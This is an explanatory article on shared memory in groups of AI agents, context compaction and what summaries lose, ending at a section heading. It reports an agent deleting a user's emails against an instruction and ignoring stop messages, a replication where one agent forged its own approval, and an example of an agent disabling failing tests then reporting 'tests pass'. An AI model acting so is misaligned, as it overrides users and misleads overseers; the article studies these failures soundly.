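# How groups of AI agents keep a shared record, and what summarising it loses

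## Shared memory in groups of AI agents and why it is shortened

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. Given a task, it chooses an action, carries it out through a tool (such as a web browser, a file editor or a program that runs code), reads the result and chooses again, until it returns an answer. Groups of agents now work together on software and research, sometimes for days. No agent can keep in view everything the group has seen, so each one works largely from shortened accounts, such as summaries, notes and shared files, and its conclusions are limited by what those accounts preserve.

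The limit comes from the *context window*, the amount of text a model can read at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* lists what fills the window: the standing instructions, every message so far, every tool result, image and document, the descriptions of the tools, and the reply the model is writing, including its reasoning. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the software around it sends the history again at every step, with the newest tool result at the end. The *record* is this full history of messages, actions and tool results before anyone shortens it.

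### Why a long task outgrows the window

Current context windows are large. Anthropic's newest models take a million tokens. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which input may fill 922,000. Anthropic's help page *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages.

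A busy agent can fill a million-token window in less than a working day. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. One step of the loop, meaning one call to the model plus the tools it sets off, took 28 seconds on average and usually added 1,700 to 1,800 tokens to the history. At that pace, an agent working for eight hours without a break would take about 1,000 steps and produce 1.8 million tokens of history, or 4,500 pages. It would fill the window in under five hours. This estimate is rough because a few very slow tool calls raise the average time. Half of all model calls finish within five seconds, so an agent with quick tools would fill the window sooner.

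Most sessions never come near the limit because they are short, and at least half consist of a single request. A later and larger count, TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?*, found that 8.8% of 8,058 sessions reached it. Those sessions averaged 3.5 compactions, in which the history is shortened, and about four in five compactions happened in the middle of the agent's work, with no new message from the user. The limit is therefore a problem for long tasks, which are the ones people want groups of agents for.

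Shortening the history saves money as well as space. The software resends the history at every step, so the user pays for the old text each time. In the median call that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model read 119,000 tokens of earlier history, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. Re-reading accounted for 59.5% of the total cost, even though providers charge only about a tenth of the normal price for cached text. The total grows with the square of the number of steps. If a future window could hold the whole working day described above, its 1,000 steps would mean reading about 900 million tokens, which would cost $450 at a cached price of 50 cents per million. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) also attributes the expense of agents to re-reading. It found that an average coding task consumed 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning problem, and that runs that used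 more tokens were not more successful.

Anthropic warns that models also become less accurate and recall less as the token count grows, an effect developers call "context rot". *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that models recall material from the middle of a long text less reliably than material from either end. It also cites MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks depend on one another across several sessions. Agents that actively managed a memory completed over 80% of these tasks, compared with roughly 45% for agents that had only a long context. Agents with larger context windows can therefore put off choosing what to keep, but they still have to choose eventually.

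So developers shorten the record. A *summary* is any shorter text that stands in for part of the record. *Compaction* replaces an agent's earlier context with a summary so that the same agent can keep working. In a *handoff*, one agent writes a text that another agent uses to continue the work. A short handoff text is a *note*.

### What a group adds

Each agent has its own context window, which is one reason to use a group. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for developers, recommends dividing work when the tasks are independent and when separate contexts improve focus. It advises using a single agent when the parts would need frequent writes to the same changing data. What one agent reads does not appear in the other agents' windows, so it has to be passed on to them, almost always in shortened form.

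OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest documented case of 2026, in which a group on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on that problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output, or about 13 million tokens per agent if spread evenly over 10,000 agents, not counting what they read. Messages arrived at an average of more than eight a second, too fast for any single agent to follow.

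OpenAI divided its agents into groups, gave different groups different versions of the problem, and let agents communicate within their own group. The researchers later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and included them in follow-up prompts. The group that found the solution had received such guidance. The researchers also moved agents from other problems and prompted them with a result that nearly 100 agents had already found, the solution to a related question about fluids without viscosity. At least one important channel between groups therefore relied on summaries of what others had found. A bad summary could have wasted effort but was very unlikely to produce a false theorem, because another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Few tasks produce results that a machine can check so completely.

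The division of labour is easier to see in smaller groups. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which did not succeed but produced a lesser result. Of 60 subagents (agents that work under another agent's direction), two developed the key ideas, 13 fed ideas to those two, 30 looked for new ideas without success, and 13 checked the work. In such a group, the two central agents depend heavily on how the others report.

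### The forms a group's memory takes

*EpiCon* (2026), a paper on agents that learn collectively, distinguishes communication, which determines how information moves among agents, from memory, which determines what remains available over time. Common ways of storing information differ mainly in who can read it and how long it lasts.

Private notes are the simplest form of memory. An agent keeps a scratchpad or file that no other agent reads. Messages between agents enter the recipient's context window and last only until the next compaction unless somebody saves them. In a shared log, every agent adds entries at the end without overwriting earlier ones. The log soon grows too long to read whole, so agents read the latest lines or a summary. In a common file repository, agents edit the same documents in place, such as program code, a plan or a page of known problems. A reader sees the current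 version, and older versions survive only if the system keeps them.

The last form is a database that an agent searches for what it needs. Some databases return the items closest in meaning to a query. Others hold facts in fixed fields and can answer a request such as "all failures of this service in the last seven days". Du notes that search by similarity scales to millions of items but loses the relations between them, such as what caused what, while fixed fields keep those relations but must be designed in advance.

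A log, repository or database that several agents read and write is a *shared store*, and one item in it is an *entry*. Turning raw history into lasting entries, or merging entries that overlap, is *consolidation*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the arrangement into a formula:

$$\text{context}_i(t) = R(M_i, q_i) \cup R(M_{\text{shared}}, q_i)$$

At time *t*, agent *i* sees only what the search *R* returns for its query *q* from its own store *M* and from the shared store. An entry that no query returns therefore has no influence on the decision, however accurate it is.

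Shared and separate memory each cause problems. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Zhongming Yu and Jishen Zhao compare agents' memory to that of multiprocessor computers. A common pool makes knowledge easy to reuse, but agents overwrite one another's entries and read outdated versions. Separate stores prevent this interference, but the agents' understanding of the work diverges. Yu and Zhao write that most real systems fall in between. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tests one such mixture, in which each agent keeps its own experiences while the team shares its procedures. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates four stores: one for the single agent, one for the institution, an archive, and one that carries a project forward. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues,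 2026) describes the most pressing open problem as consistency, meaning what an agent may rely on when others are reading and writing at the same time.

Much of this vocabulary comes from the study of people. The sociologist Maurice Halbwachs developed the idea of collective memory in a 1925 book on the social frameworks of memory. The term now covers the memories that a group shares and that form part of its identity. In 1985 the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed "transactive memory", at first for couples. Each partner remembers some things and also remembers what the other knows, so together they can draw on more than either remembers alone. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* uses the term for one of its agents' stores. The parallel is imperfect because a person can usually still ask their spouse, whereas an agent that has gone through compaction may have only its own summary to consult.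 Frederic Bartlett's experiments of 1932 are the closest parallel to the problem with summaries. Bartlett had people pass stories and descriptions along a chain, each retelling what they had heard from the last. Detail dropped out, and what survived depended on what the tellers already knew. Bartlett concluded that people reconstruct information when they remember it rather than copying it.

### One fact on its way to a decision

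An invented example shows where the damage can occur. A group of agents maintains the billing software of an online shop. On Tuesday, agent A runs large refund jobs on a test server that uses version 3.2 of a payment library. In 3 of 20 runs, a batch of more than 500 refunds times out. A finds no cause, and the server itself may be at fault. All of this is in the record, scattered over several thousand tokens of program output.

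That afternoon A's context window fills up, and compaction reduces the episode to "Batches above 500 sometimes time out on the test server, cause unclear." A then writes an entry in the shared store advising the other agents to keep refund batches to 500 or fewer. On Thursday another agent tidies the store and merges the entry into a page of known limits as "Refund batches: maximum 500". The following week agent B has 12,000 refunds to send. It finds this limit, splits the job into 24 batches and tells the shop that some customers will get their money a day late.

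B has acted sensibly on what it found, but its decision is *grounded* only if we can trace it to evidence in the record that supports it. The fact could have become wrong in several ways before it reached B, and these need different remedies.

If A's summary had left out the timeouts, B would have found nothing and sent all 12,000 refunds at once. Omissions are hard for the receiving agent to notice, because a missing line looks the same as a subject on which there was nothing to report. Du gives the example of a *constraint*, an instruction about how work must or must not be done, as distinct from what it should produce. A user tells an agent on the first day never to call the production database directly. After a week of 50 interactions a day, the history has been summarised at least three times, and a rare instruction of this kind tends to be gone by the third. Du does not measure how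 often this happens. A suitable measure would be *retention*, the share of specified facts or constraints still present after compaction or a handoff. Even so, average retention can mislead. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a summary can score well on overall recall and still lack the one identifier or date that a later action needs.

Summarising could also have changed the fact. "Above 500" might become "above 50", and B would then send 240 batches. A more likely error is replacing "3 of 20 runs timed out" with "batches above 500 fail", which is shorter and sounds more definite. Anyone who still has the record can catch such a change by comparing it with the summary.

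In the example, the entry keeps the number but loses its *provenance*, the stored link to its source that records who said or observed it, when, and on what evidence. B cannot tell whether "Maximum 500" came from the payment company's manual or from three unexplained timeouts on a test machine. Without the source, B also cannot see that A never established a maximum at all. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists "provenance collapse" among four ways in which shared memory fails. Losing provenance matters more between agents than within one, because A may still have the test results in its context, while B has only the entry.

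Finally, the fact could have expired. Say version 3.3 of the library, installed on Friday, fixes the timeouts. The entry may have been complete, correct and fully sourced on Tuesday, and checking it against Tuesday's record would still confirm it. Only a new test would show that it is out of date. Ding and colleagues warn that an old summary can even override new evidence, because nothing marks it as expired and the search may rank it higher.

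These losses make one another worse. If the entry had kept the words "library 3.2", B would have had a reason to test the limit again after the upgrade. Without them, the limit looks permanent. B's announcement of late refunds may then become another entry, and an agent that reads it will learn about the delay but not the timeouts behind it. On Tuesday the version number was probably the least interesting detail in the output, and A had no way of knowing that a later question would depend on it.

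## Deciding what a summary must preserve

Agent A could have summarised the refund timeouts better, but no short summary would have served every later question. A short summary must omit some details, and which omissions matter depends on decisions nobody has made yet. Information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, defines this limit precisely.

### What no summary can do

There are many more possible histories than possible short summaries, so some different histories must produce the same summary. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026) base an argument on this in *KVMEM*. Let $C$ be the compaction step, and suppose two different histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ produce the same text, so that $C(h_1) = C(h_2)$. If the answer to a question depends on how the histories differ, an agent that has only the summary has no basis for answering differently in the two cases. For example,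 agent A's sentence "Batches above 500 sometimes time out on the test server, cause unclear" would have been the same for version 3.2 of the payment library as for version 3.1, so agent B cannot work out the version from that sentence, however long it thinks.

The *data processing inequality* extends the argument to partial knowledge. Let $s$ be the true state of affairs that matters to a decision, $h$ the history and $m$ the summary. The summariser sees only the history, so the three form a chain, $s \to h \to m$. Mutual information, written $I(s;m)$, measures in bits how much $m$ reduces uncertainty about $s$ on average. For any such chain,

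$$I(s;m) \le I(s;h).$$

*Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applies the inequality to agents that work from their own summaries. A summary of a summary cannot restore what the first one left out, so the agent that tidied the store on Thursday could not have recovered the version number from A's text.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) proves the matching result for errors, which is that the lowest error rate achievable from a summary is never below the lowest achievable from the full context. Anyone who has the full context could write the same summary and decide from it alone, with the same error rate as the summary's reader. The best use of the full context must therefore be at least as good.

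The limit applies only to an agent that decides from the summary alone. If B reopens the record or repeats the test, it has another source. The proof also assumes ideal readers, whereas real models often use long texts badly.

### What the reader should believe

Liu and colleagues also derive what an agent should believe when it has only the summary:

$$P(s \mid m) = \sum_h P(s \mid h)\, P(h \mid m)$$

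The reader's correct belief is an average over every history that could have produced the summary, weighted by how probable each history is given the summary.

Suppose A has tested a new release of the billing software, and only two histories are possible. In the clean history, all 400 tests passed, and such releases turn out to be faulty 2% of the time. In the patched history, 12 refund tests failed, A switched them off as unreliable, and the other 388 passed. Releases like that are faulty 60% of the time. The histories are equally likely, and A summarises either one as "tests pass". B's correct belief is then

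$$0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.31.$$

B's figure of 31% is the best B can do, but no release in the example has that risk. The figure is about fifteen times too high for the clean release and half the true risk for the patched one.

The damage depends on what B has to decide. Suppose a faulty release costs the shop $10,000 and a delay costs $2,000. B should then delay whenever the risk of a fault exceeds 20%. With the full history, B would ship the clean release at an expected cost of $200 and delay the patched one at a cost of $2,000, an average of $1,100. If B sees only "tests pass", it should delay every release at $2,000 each, so the missing detail costs $900 per release. If B instead assumes from that phrase that every release is safe and ships them all, the expected cost rises to $3,100 per release.

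B's belief should also depend on how often A mentions switched-off tests. If A did so half the time, a bare "tests pass" would more often come from the clean history, and the correct figure would fall to 21%. An agent reading a stranger's note seldom knows the writer's habits, and a language model may not do this averaging at all.

Liu and colleagues tried to measure how clear a picture each summary gives. They asked the model what progress it had made and what information it still needed, then measured how uncertain it was about each word of its reply. Rewarding low uncertainty during training raised a small model's average accuracy on long question-answering tasks from 78.9% to 81.2%. When they asked for the final answer instead and rewarded low uncertainty about that, accuracy fell to 77.7%, which they attributed to premature certainty. Low uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that a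 summary is good, since even a bare "tests pass" would leave many readers confident.

### When a short summary loses nothing

A summary is a *sufficient statistic* for a question if, once you know the summary, the rest of the history would not change the probabilities of the possible answers. If the 20 refund runs were independent and equally likely to fail, "3 of 20 timed out" is sufficient for estimating the failure rate. The same count is not sufficient for judging whether the server was getting worse during the afternoon, because that requires knowing the order of the results.

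A good decision often doesn't require an accurate estimate. If delaying the release cost $7,000 instead of $2,000, B should ship whether the version is clean or patched, so the summary "tests pass" would do no harm even though it hides a thirtyfold difference in risk. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) proves the general rule that, for a given question, a set of histories can share one summary without harm exactly when a single action is best, or close enough to best, for all of them.

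Several histories may have no action in common even when every pair of them does. Suppose one history allows actions *a* and *b*, another *b* and *c*, and another *a* and *c*. Each pair shares an action, but no action suits all three. An agent that tidies a store by comparing its original entries two at a time can miss such a conflict. Finding the best grouping for a fixed number of summaries is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

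Similar wording is a poor guide to which histories can share a summary. "Batches above 500 time out on version 3.2" and the same sentence about version 3.3 differ by one character, but they imply different batch sizes after an upgrade from 3.2 to 3.3. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* found a rank correlation of only 0.10 between similarity of description and compatibility of evidence. Selecting by description recovered 66% of the evidence needed, while a method that separates items that would lead to conflicting answers recovered 83% with the same reading budget.

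### Trading length against damage

Usually something useful has to go. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory, published in 1959, relates the number of bits stored or sent to the error one is prepared to accept. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (2024) applied it to the texts that people give language models, and Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, extended it to agents' memory. In simplified notation, the problem is to choose a compaction method $C$ that solves

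$$\min_C \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(\text{decision}(C(h), q),\, y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{length}(C(h)) \le B,$$

where $q$ is a later question, $y$ its correct answer and $B$ the space available. The average runs over histories and questions. The $900 in the release example is a loss of this kind.

Colaco and Lahjouji derive a minimum error rate for a summary with too little space:

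$$P_{\text{error}} \ge \frac{H(Y \mid Q) - B - 1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

Here $H(Y \mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer in bits once the question is known, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers. If the answer is one of 1,024 equally likely order numbers, its uncertainty is 10 bits. A summary that keeps 4 of them must lead to errors at least half the time. The actual error rate is about 98%, because 4 bits still leave 64 candidates, so a partly remembered order number is nearly useless. This is why identifiers, dates and version numbers are hard to shorten, even though the gist of a discussion shortens well.

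The calculation requires the probabilities of future questions. A summariser rarely has these, so it must guess how much damage dropping an item would do. Colaco and Lahjouji interpret the usual importance scores, such as how recent an item is or how important a model judges it to be, as rough estimates of that damage.

A message can need to be much longer when its writer doesn't know what question it must answer. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) study a case in which one agent holds a repair manual with a yes-or-no entry for each error code and another agent knows which code has come up. If the agent with the manual learns the code first, it can answer with one bit. If it must write before learning the code, a reliable message needs a number of bits that grows in proportion to the manual, roughly 64 for 64 unrelated entries. Colaco and Lahjouji put the extra bits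 needed when the question is unknown at the entropy of the question, which is only 6 bits in this case, so their figure can be far too low.

In Chu and Shen's experiment, messages could be no longer than 64 tokens. Agents that asked for the code first got all 100 cases right, while agents that sent as many entries as would fit got 74 right. A compact encoding removed this difference for manuals of up to 64 entries, since the whole manual then fitted into the message. Unlike live agents exchanging messages, an agent compacting its history can't ask what a later reader will want.

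### Readers that cannot use what they receive

A summary may contain everything a decision requires and still fail. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, prove that on some tasks a limited reader makes no errors with the raw context but does little better than chance with such a summary, because it cannot use the information in that form. In their account, shortening helps when the burden it removes from the reader outweighs the information lost and any difficulty the new form adds.

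In their measurements, a short message from a larger model helped a small Qwen model on one benchmark and hurt it on the other. The small model had to name the right item and the right type of action for its next step, given no message, the short message or the full context. On ContextBench, which tests the use of program code, it scored 63% with no message, 78% with the short message and 29% with the full context. On ToolSandbox, where agents operate software tools, it scored 89% with no message, 65% with the short message and 90% with the full context.

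Dense codes can also be hard to read. When Chu and Shen packed a manual of 1,024 entries into a single message, the receiving model had every entry but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. With eight times as much room to reason, it answered all 25 correctly.

Keeping the full history in context can hurt performance more than summarising it. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, had agents reconcile a ledger, one transaction per step. At 20, 50 and 100 steps, a single agent with the whole history did worse than a chain of agents that each worked for five steps and then passed on a summary. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, since the single agent had the information but used it less reliably as its context grew.

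### Many readers and scattered evidence

Readers of a shared store have different questions. An agent setting batch sizes needs the 500 limit, one investigating access needs to know which account ran the jobs, and one answering customers needs the dates of late refunds. Ivry (2026), in *Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models*, works out a simple case in which two questions depend on two independent facts. A summary written before anyone asks must hold both facts, while one written afterwards needs only the relevant one. A summary written in advance therefore gets longer with each kind of reader who needs facts the others don't.

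A summary can fail one reader while average accuracy barely changes. If accuracy on one of ten equally common kinds of question falls from 90% to 40% and the rest stay the same, the average drops by only five points. Ivry therefore sets a separate limit on the damage to each kind of question. Colaco and Lahjouji's bound covers one summary and one question, and they say it does not yet show how large a shared store must be when its readers need different amounts of information.

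An entry can be shorter when its readers already know some of what it would say. *Memory Is Communication* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which one agent used made-up symbols to tell another which of four shapes to pick. When the target almost always repeated, the agents needed only one symbol, compared with an average of 2.67 when targets were random. When the targets followed a hidden cycle that was just as predictable in principle, messages did not get shorter. The experiment was small, with three or six runs for each setting, but it suggests that a writer can safely omit only what the reader has actually learned.

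A harder problem arises when observations are informative only in combination. Chu and Shen describe one agent that knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. Each type is equally likely, so each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it has seen. The agents can't tell whether the connectors match by exchanging these estimates; they need to exchange the connector types. In a fuller version with capacities and temperatures, combining the agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

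Probability estimates are enough when the observations are independent given the true state, as when three sensors make unrelated errors about the same machine. The group can then combine the estimates exactly, provided it counts shared evidence only once. When the answer depends on how the observations fit together, each agent's conclusion leaves out details that the others need. The same can happen over time, when successive agents each see one piece of a pattern.

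Psychologists have studied a related problem in human groups since Garold Stasser and William Titus's work of 1985. In a *hidden profile*, the facts everyone knows favour a plausible but inferior option, and the better one becomes clear only when members pool the facts they hold individually. People tend to mention and repeat what several members already know, so the decisive facts may never come up. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gives a formal version of the hidden profile for language models. *Consilience* (2026) reports that HiddenBench, a test of 15 language models, showed persistent failures to combine scattered evidence, and that larger models were not reliably better at it. A summariser that treats repetition as a sign of importance would make the problem worse, because often only one agent has reported the decisive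 fact.

Writers can also plan their reports together. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) consider two providers who must offer the same appointment slot. Suppose there are 100 slots, numbered 00 to 99, and each provider has one free slot and can report only one digit of its number. If both report the tens digit and the digits agree, ten slots remain possible, and the coordinator may need ten further checks. If one reports the tens digit and the other reports the units digit, only one slot remains possible, and two checks settle it. The reports are equally short and accurate in both cases, but the second pair narrows the search further because each report gives a digit that the other omits.

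### Sorting material by the decisions it serves

No formula yet predicts how far a given model can shorten a given record without harm, so developers have to measure it. Colaco and Lahjouji point out that the theory's proven limits mostly describe worst cases, while developers routinely cut prompts to about a twentieth of their length because ordinary text is so repetitive.

The theory does suggest how to decide what to keep. A developer can list the decisions that the record must support and ask, for each one, which histories would call for different actions. The summary has to keep those histories apart. Whatever serves a listed decision can then go in word for word, go in condensed, or stay outside the summary with a note of where to find it. For the billing software, the list might look like this:

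| Material | Decision it serves | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Never call the production database directly" | Every later action on customer data | Word for word, because a paraphrase may change its scope |
| 3 of 20 batches above 500 timed out, library 3.2, test server | Batch size, and whether to test again after an upgrade | Word for word, including the version |
| Causes that A ruled out | Where to look next | Condensed to one line each, with the reason |
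| Several thousand tokens of program output | Finding the cause later | Looked up again, from a saved location |
| Library version now installed | Whether the old limit still applies | Looked up again, because it changes |

The last two rows avoid the limit set by the data processing inequality because the agent no longer decides from the summary alone. Colaco and Lahjouji make this a design principle: a system should never irreversibly discard information that would be hard to recover. It can discard raw output from a test that takes a minute to repeat, but should keep output from a failure that nobody can reproduce. Keeping the original record in cheap storage also lets agents look up details for decisions that the developer failed to list.

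A saved record helps only if the summary gives the reader a reason to open it. Ao and colleagues describe a service centre that has regular staff for eleven of twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the twelfth. A specialist could report whether one particular provider is free, which sometimes completes the plan at once. The specialist could instead use a report of the same length to state whether anyone suitable is free. If the answer is yes, the coordinator knows which record is worth reading. Ao and colleagues prove that choosing reports only by how often they finish the job immediately can increase the amount of later reading by an arbitrarily large factor.

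"Tests pass" gives B no reason to look further. "388 tests pass, 12 refund tests switched off after failing, log saved" is a few words longer, but it lets B tell the 2% release from the 60% one. It also tells B there is a log to check.

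## Compacting one agent's history

Few developers draw up a list of decisions like the one for the billing software. In most systems, the agent's own model writes a general summary when the context window is nearly full, and the agent continues from there. The summary is usually good enough for the agent to finish the task, but it can leave out instructions that the user thought still applied.

### From a full window to a fresh one

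After each step, the software around the agent counts the tokens in the history $H$. It starts compaction when that length, $\ell(H)$, reaches a set fraction $\alpha$ of the context window $L_{\max}$:

$$\ell(H) \ge \alpha L_{\max}$$

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) say that agents usually compact their history when it fills 90–95% of the context window. An agent with a million-token window would then first compact at 900,000 tokens or later.

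The software next adds a request for a summary to the end of the history. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two such prompts. Anthropic's is a general request for anything that would help the agent continue, such as the state of the task, next steps and lessons learned. The Pi prompt, which the personal assistant OpenClaw uses, prescribes fixed headings, including the goal, constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions and next steps.

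The model's summary then replaces the history. The fresh context contains the developer's standing instructions, the summary and a message to continue. Some systems also keep the latest few exchanges word for word. The standing instructions are kept because the software sends them again with every call, but a rule the user typed into the conversation survives only if the summary includes it.

These summaries are very short. In Wang and colleagues' tests, histories of 100,000 tokens shrank by a factor of 182 on average, which is like reducing 250 pages to a page and a half. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) found that summaries grow much more slowly than the histories they cover. Across four open-weight models (models that anyone can download), the input grew 48-fold, from 2,000 to 98,000 tokens, while the average summary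 only tripled, from 981 to 3,015 tokens. Asking for a "very detailed" summary made little difference. Cim and colleagues suspect that the models learned how long a summary should be from training examples about a page long.

A summary also depends partly on chance. Cim and colleagues had each model summarise the same 96,000-token history ten times. Depending on the model, the standard deviation of the summary's length was between 43% and 172% of the average, and the content varied too.

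### The inbox incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on a programming blog, include the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway and kept going despite several messages telling it to stop. Yue had to run to the computer hosting the agent to shut it down.

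Yue said the same instruction had worked on a small "toy" inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". The diagnosis is plausible but rests on Yue's account. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction found in the agent's files, but was not sure those were all of them.

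Wang and colleagues recreated the situation under controlled conditions. Their agent ran on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and had tools to list, read and delete emails. The inbox held 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens. A scripted user asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it with the Pi prompt. After that, the user sent only messages such as "Keep going."

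Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. In 28 of those, the summary omitted the instruction, even though the Pi prompt has a heading for constraints.

The 100 sessions came from only 20 histories. Wang and colleagues compacted each history once, then continued it five times, with a different message each time. Five of the 20 summaries kept the rule. Agents deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions that used those summaries and in 28 of the 75 that used the others.

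A second run gives better evidence that the missing rule contributed to the deletions. Wang and colleagues repeated the 100 continuations from the same summaries and mailboxes, but restated the rule in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the missing rule explains many of the deletions but not all. In one of the 13, the agent wrote something resembling an approval itself and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

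### How much survives one compaction

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules, such as using metric units or never sending emails on the user's behalf. They inserted one rule at a time into the first message of a long history, taken from ordinary chats, agents using tools or agents doing research. They then compacted the history and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the summary still stated the rule. A human annotator agreed with GPT-5.4 in all 50 cases compared.

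The eight methods kept an average of 17% of the rules, but their results varied widely. Two methods don't write a summary, and they lost practically every rule. One of these keeps only the last five exchanges, and the other deletes individual tokens. Four set-ups with open-weight models kept about 9%. GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50% on longer histories of 220,000 tokens, but its results ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the prompt and the kind of history.

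Wang and colleagues built each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations, and these histories had the lowest retention. Such artificial histories may exaggerate the problem, so the researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, together with the work of the agents that handled those requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

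Users can make a rule only somewhat more likely to survive summarising. For one model, calling a rule important raised retention from 9% to 22% on the tool-using histories. Repeating a rule up to about ten times helped, but there was little gain after 30. Rules stated later in the history also survived more often, probably because they were closer to the request for a summary.

A rule matters only if the agent follows it, so Wang and colleagues also measured compliance. They asked a model to choose between two responses, one of which broke the rule. A model that has never seen the rule gets about half of these right, so the raw score overstates what compaction preserved. *Effective retention* corrects for this:

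$$\text{ER} = \frac{c_{\text{compacted}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}{c_{\text{restated}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}$$

Each $c$ is a compliance rate: after compaction, with no rule in the history, and with the rule restated just before the question. A value of 1 means compaction did no harm, and 0 means the rule might as well never have existed. In the best open-weight set-up for tool-using histories, the three rates were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%:

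$$\text{ER} = \frac{60.7 - 46.1}{98.4 - 46.1} \approx 0.28$$

Most of the shortfall from 1 came from the model overlooking a rule in a very long text, rather than from compaction. With the full history, including the rule, the same model complied only 65.1% of the time, which would score 0.36.

Compaction reduced compliance more when the model could write freely and call tools than when it chose between two answers. On six of the rules, and with a different summarising prompt, compliance was 73.4% with the full history and 31.8% after compaction. It was 27.8% when the rule was never given and 99.7% when the software restated it. This test is closer to what an agent does at work, so it is a better guide to how much compaction lowers compliance.

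### When to compact

Compacting early gives the model less text to summarise at once. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, a rule at the start of a tool-using history survived 36% of the time at 100,000 tokens, 59% at 50,000 and about 90% at 10,000.

The advantage largely disappears once you count the extra passes. If each pass at a given size has the same chance of keeping a rule, regardless of earlier passes, two passes at 50,000 tokens would keep $0.59^2 \approx 0.35$ of rules and ten passes at 10,000 would keep $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, about the same as one pass at 100,000.

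Early compaction also takes time, because the agent waits while the model writes the summary. In Cim and colleagues' tests of two smaller models, compacting at 16,000 tokens took 51–62% of the total running time, while compacting at 96,000 took 9–15%.

Salle and colleagues tested how compaction affects finished work by running the coding agent OpenCode on three demanding benchmarks. In PaperBench, agents reproduce machine-learning papers. In ProgramBench, they rebuild a program they can run, without seeing its code. In PostTrainBench, they improve a small language model by training it. The compaction thresholds ranged from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28. At the highest, each averaged two or fewer.

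The compaction threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 and above but only 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench scores stayed level. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to show whether the threshold affected any model.

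The timing of a summary may matter more than the token count. A summary in the middle of a derivation can discard the partial result the model needs next. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that summarised its work on competition mathematics at fixed intervals. Of the answers that changed between right and wrong after a summary, 40.4% went from right to wrong.

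Li and colleagues instead ask the model at intervals whether this is a good time to compact. The model should compact when it has finished a sub-task, and carry on when it is stuck or in the middle of a derivation. With a similar number of tokens, this method scored higher than fixed-interval summaries in 11 of 12 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark. For one model, the average score rose from 40.1% to 47.3%. The models in the mathematics tests were small, so larger ones may gain less.

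### Which model writes the summary

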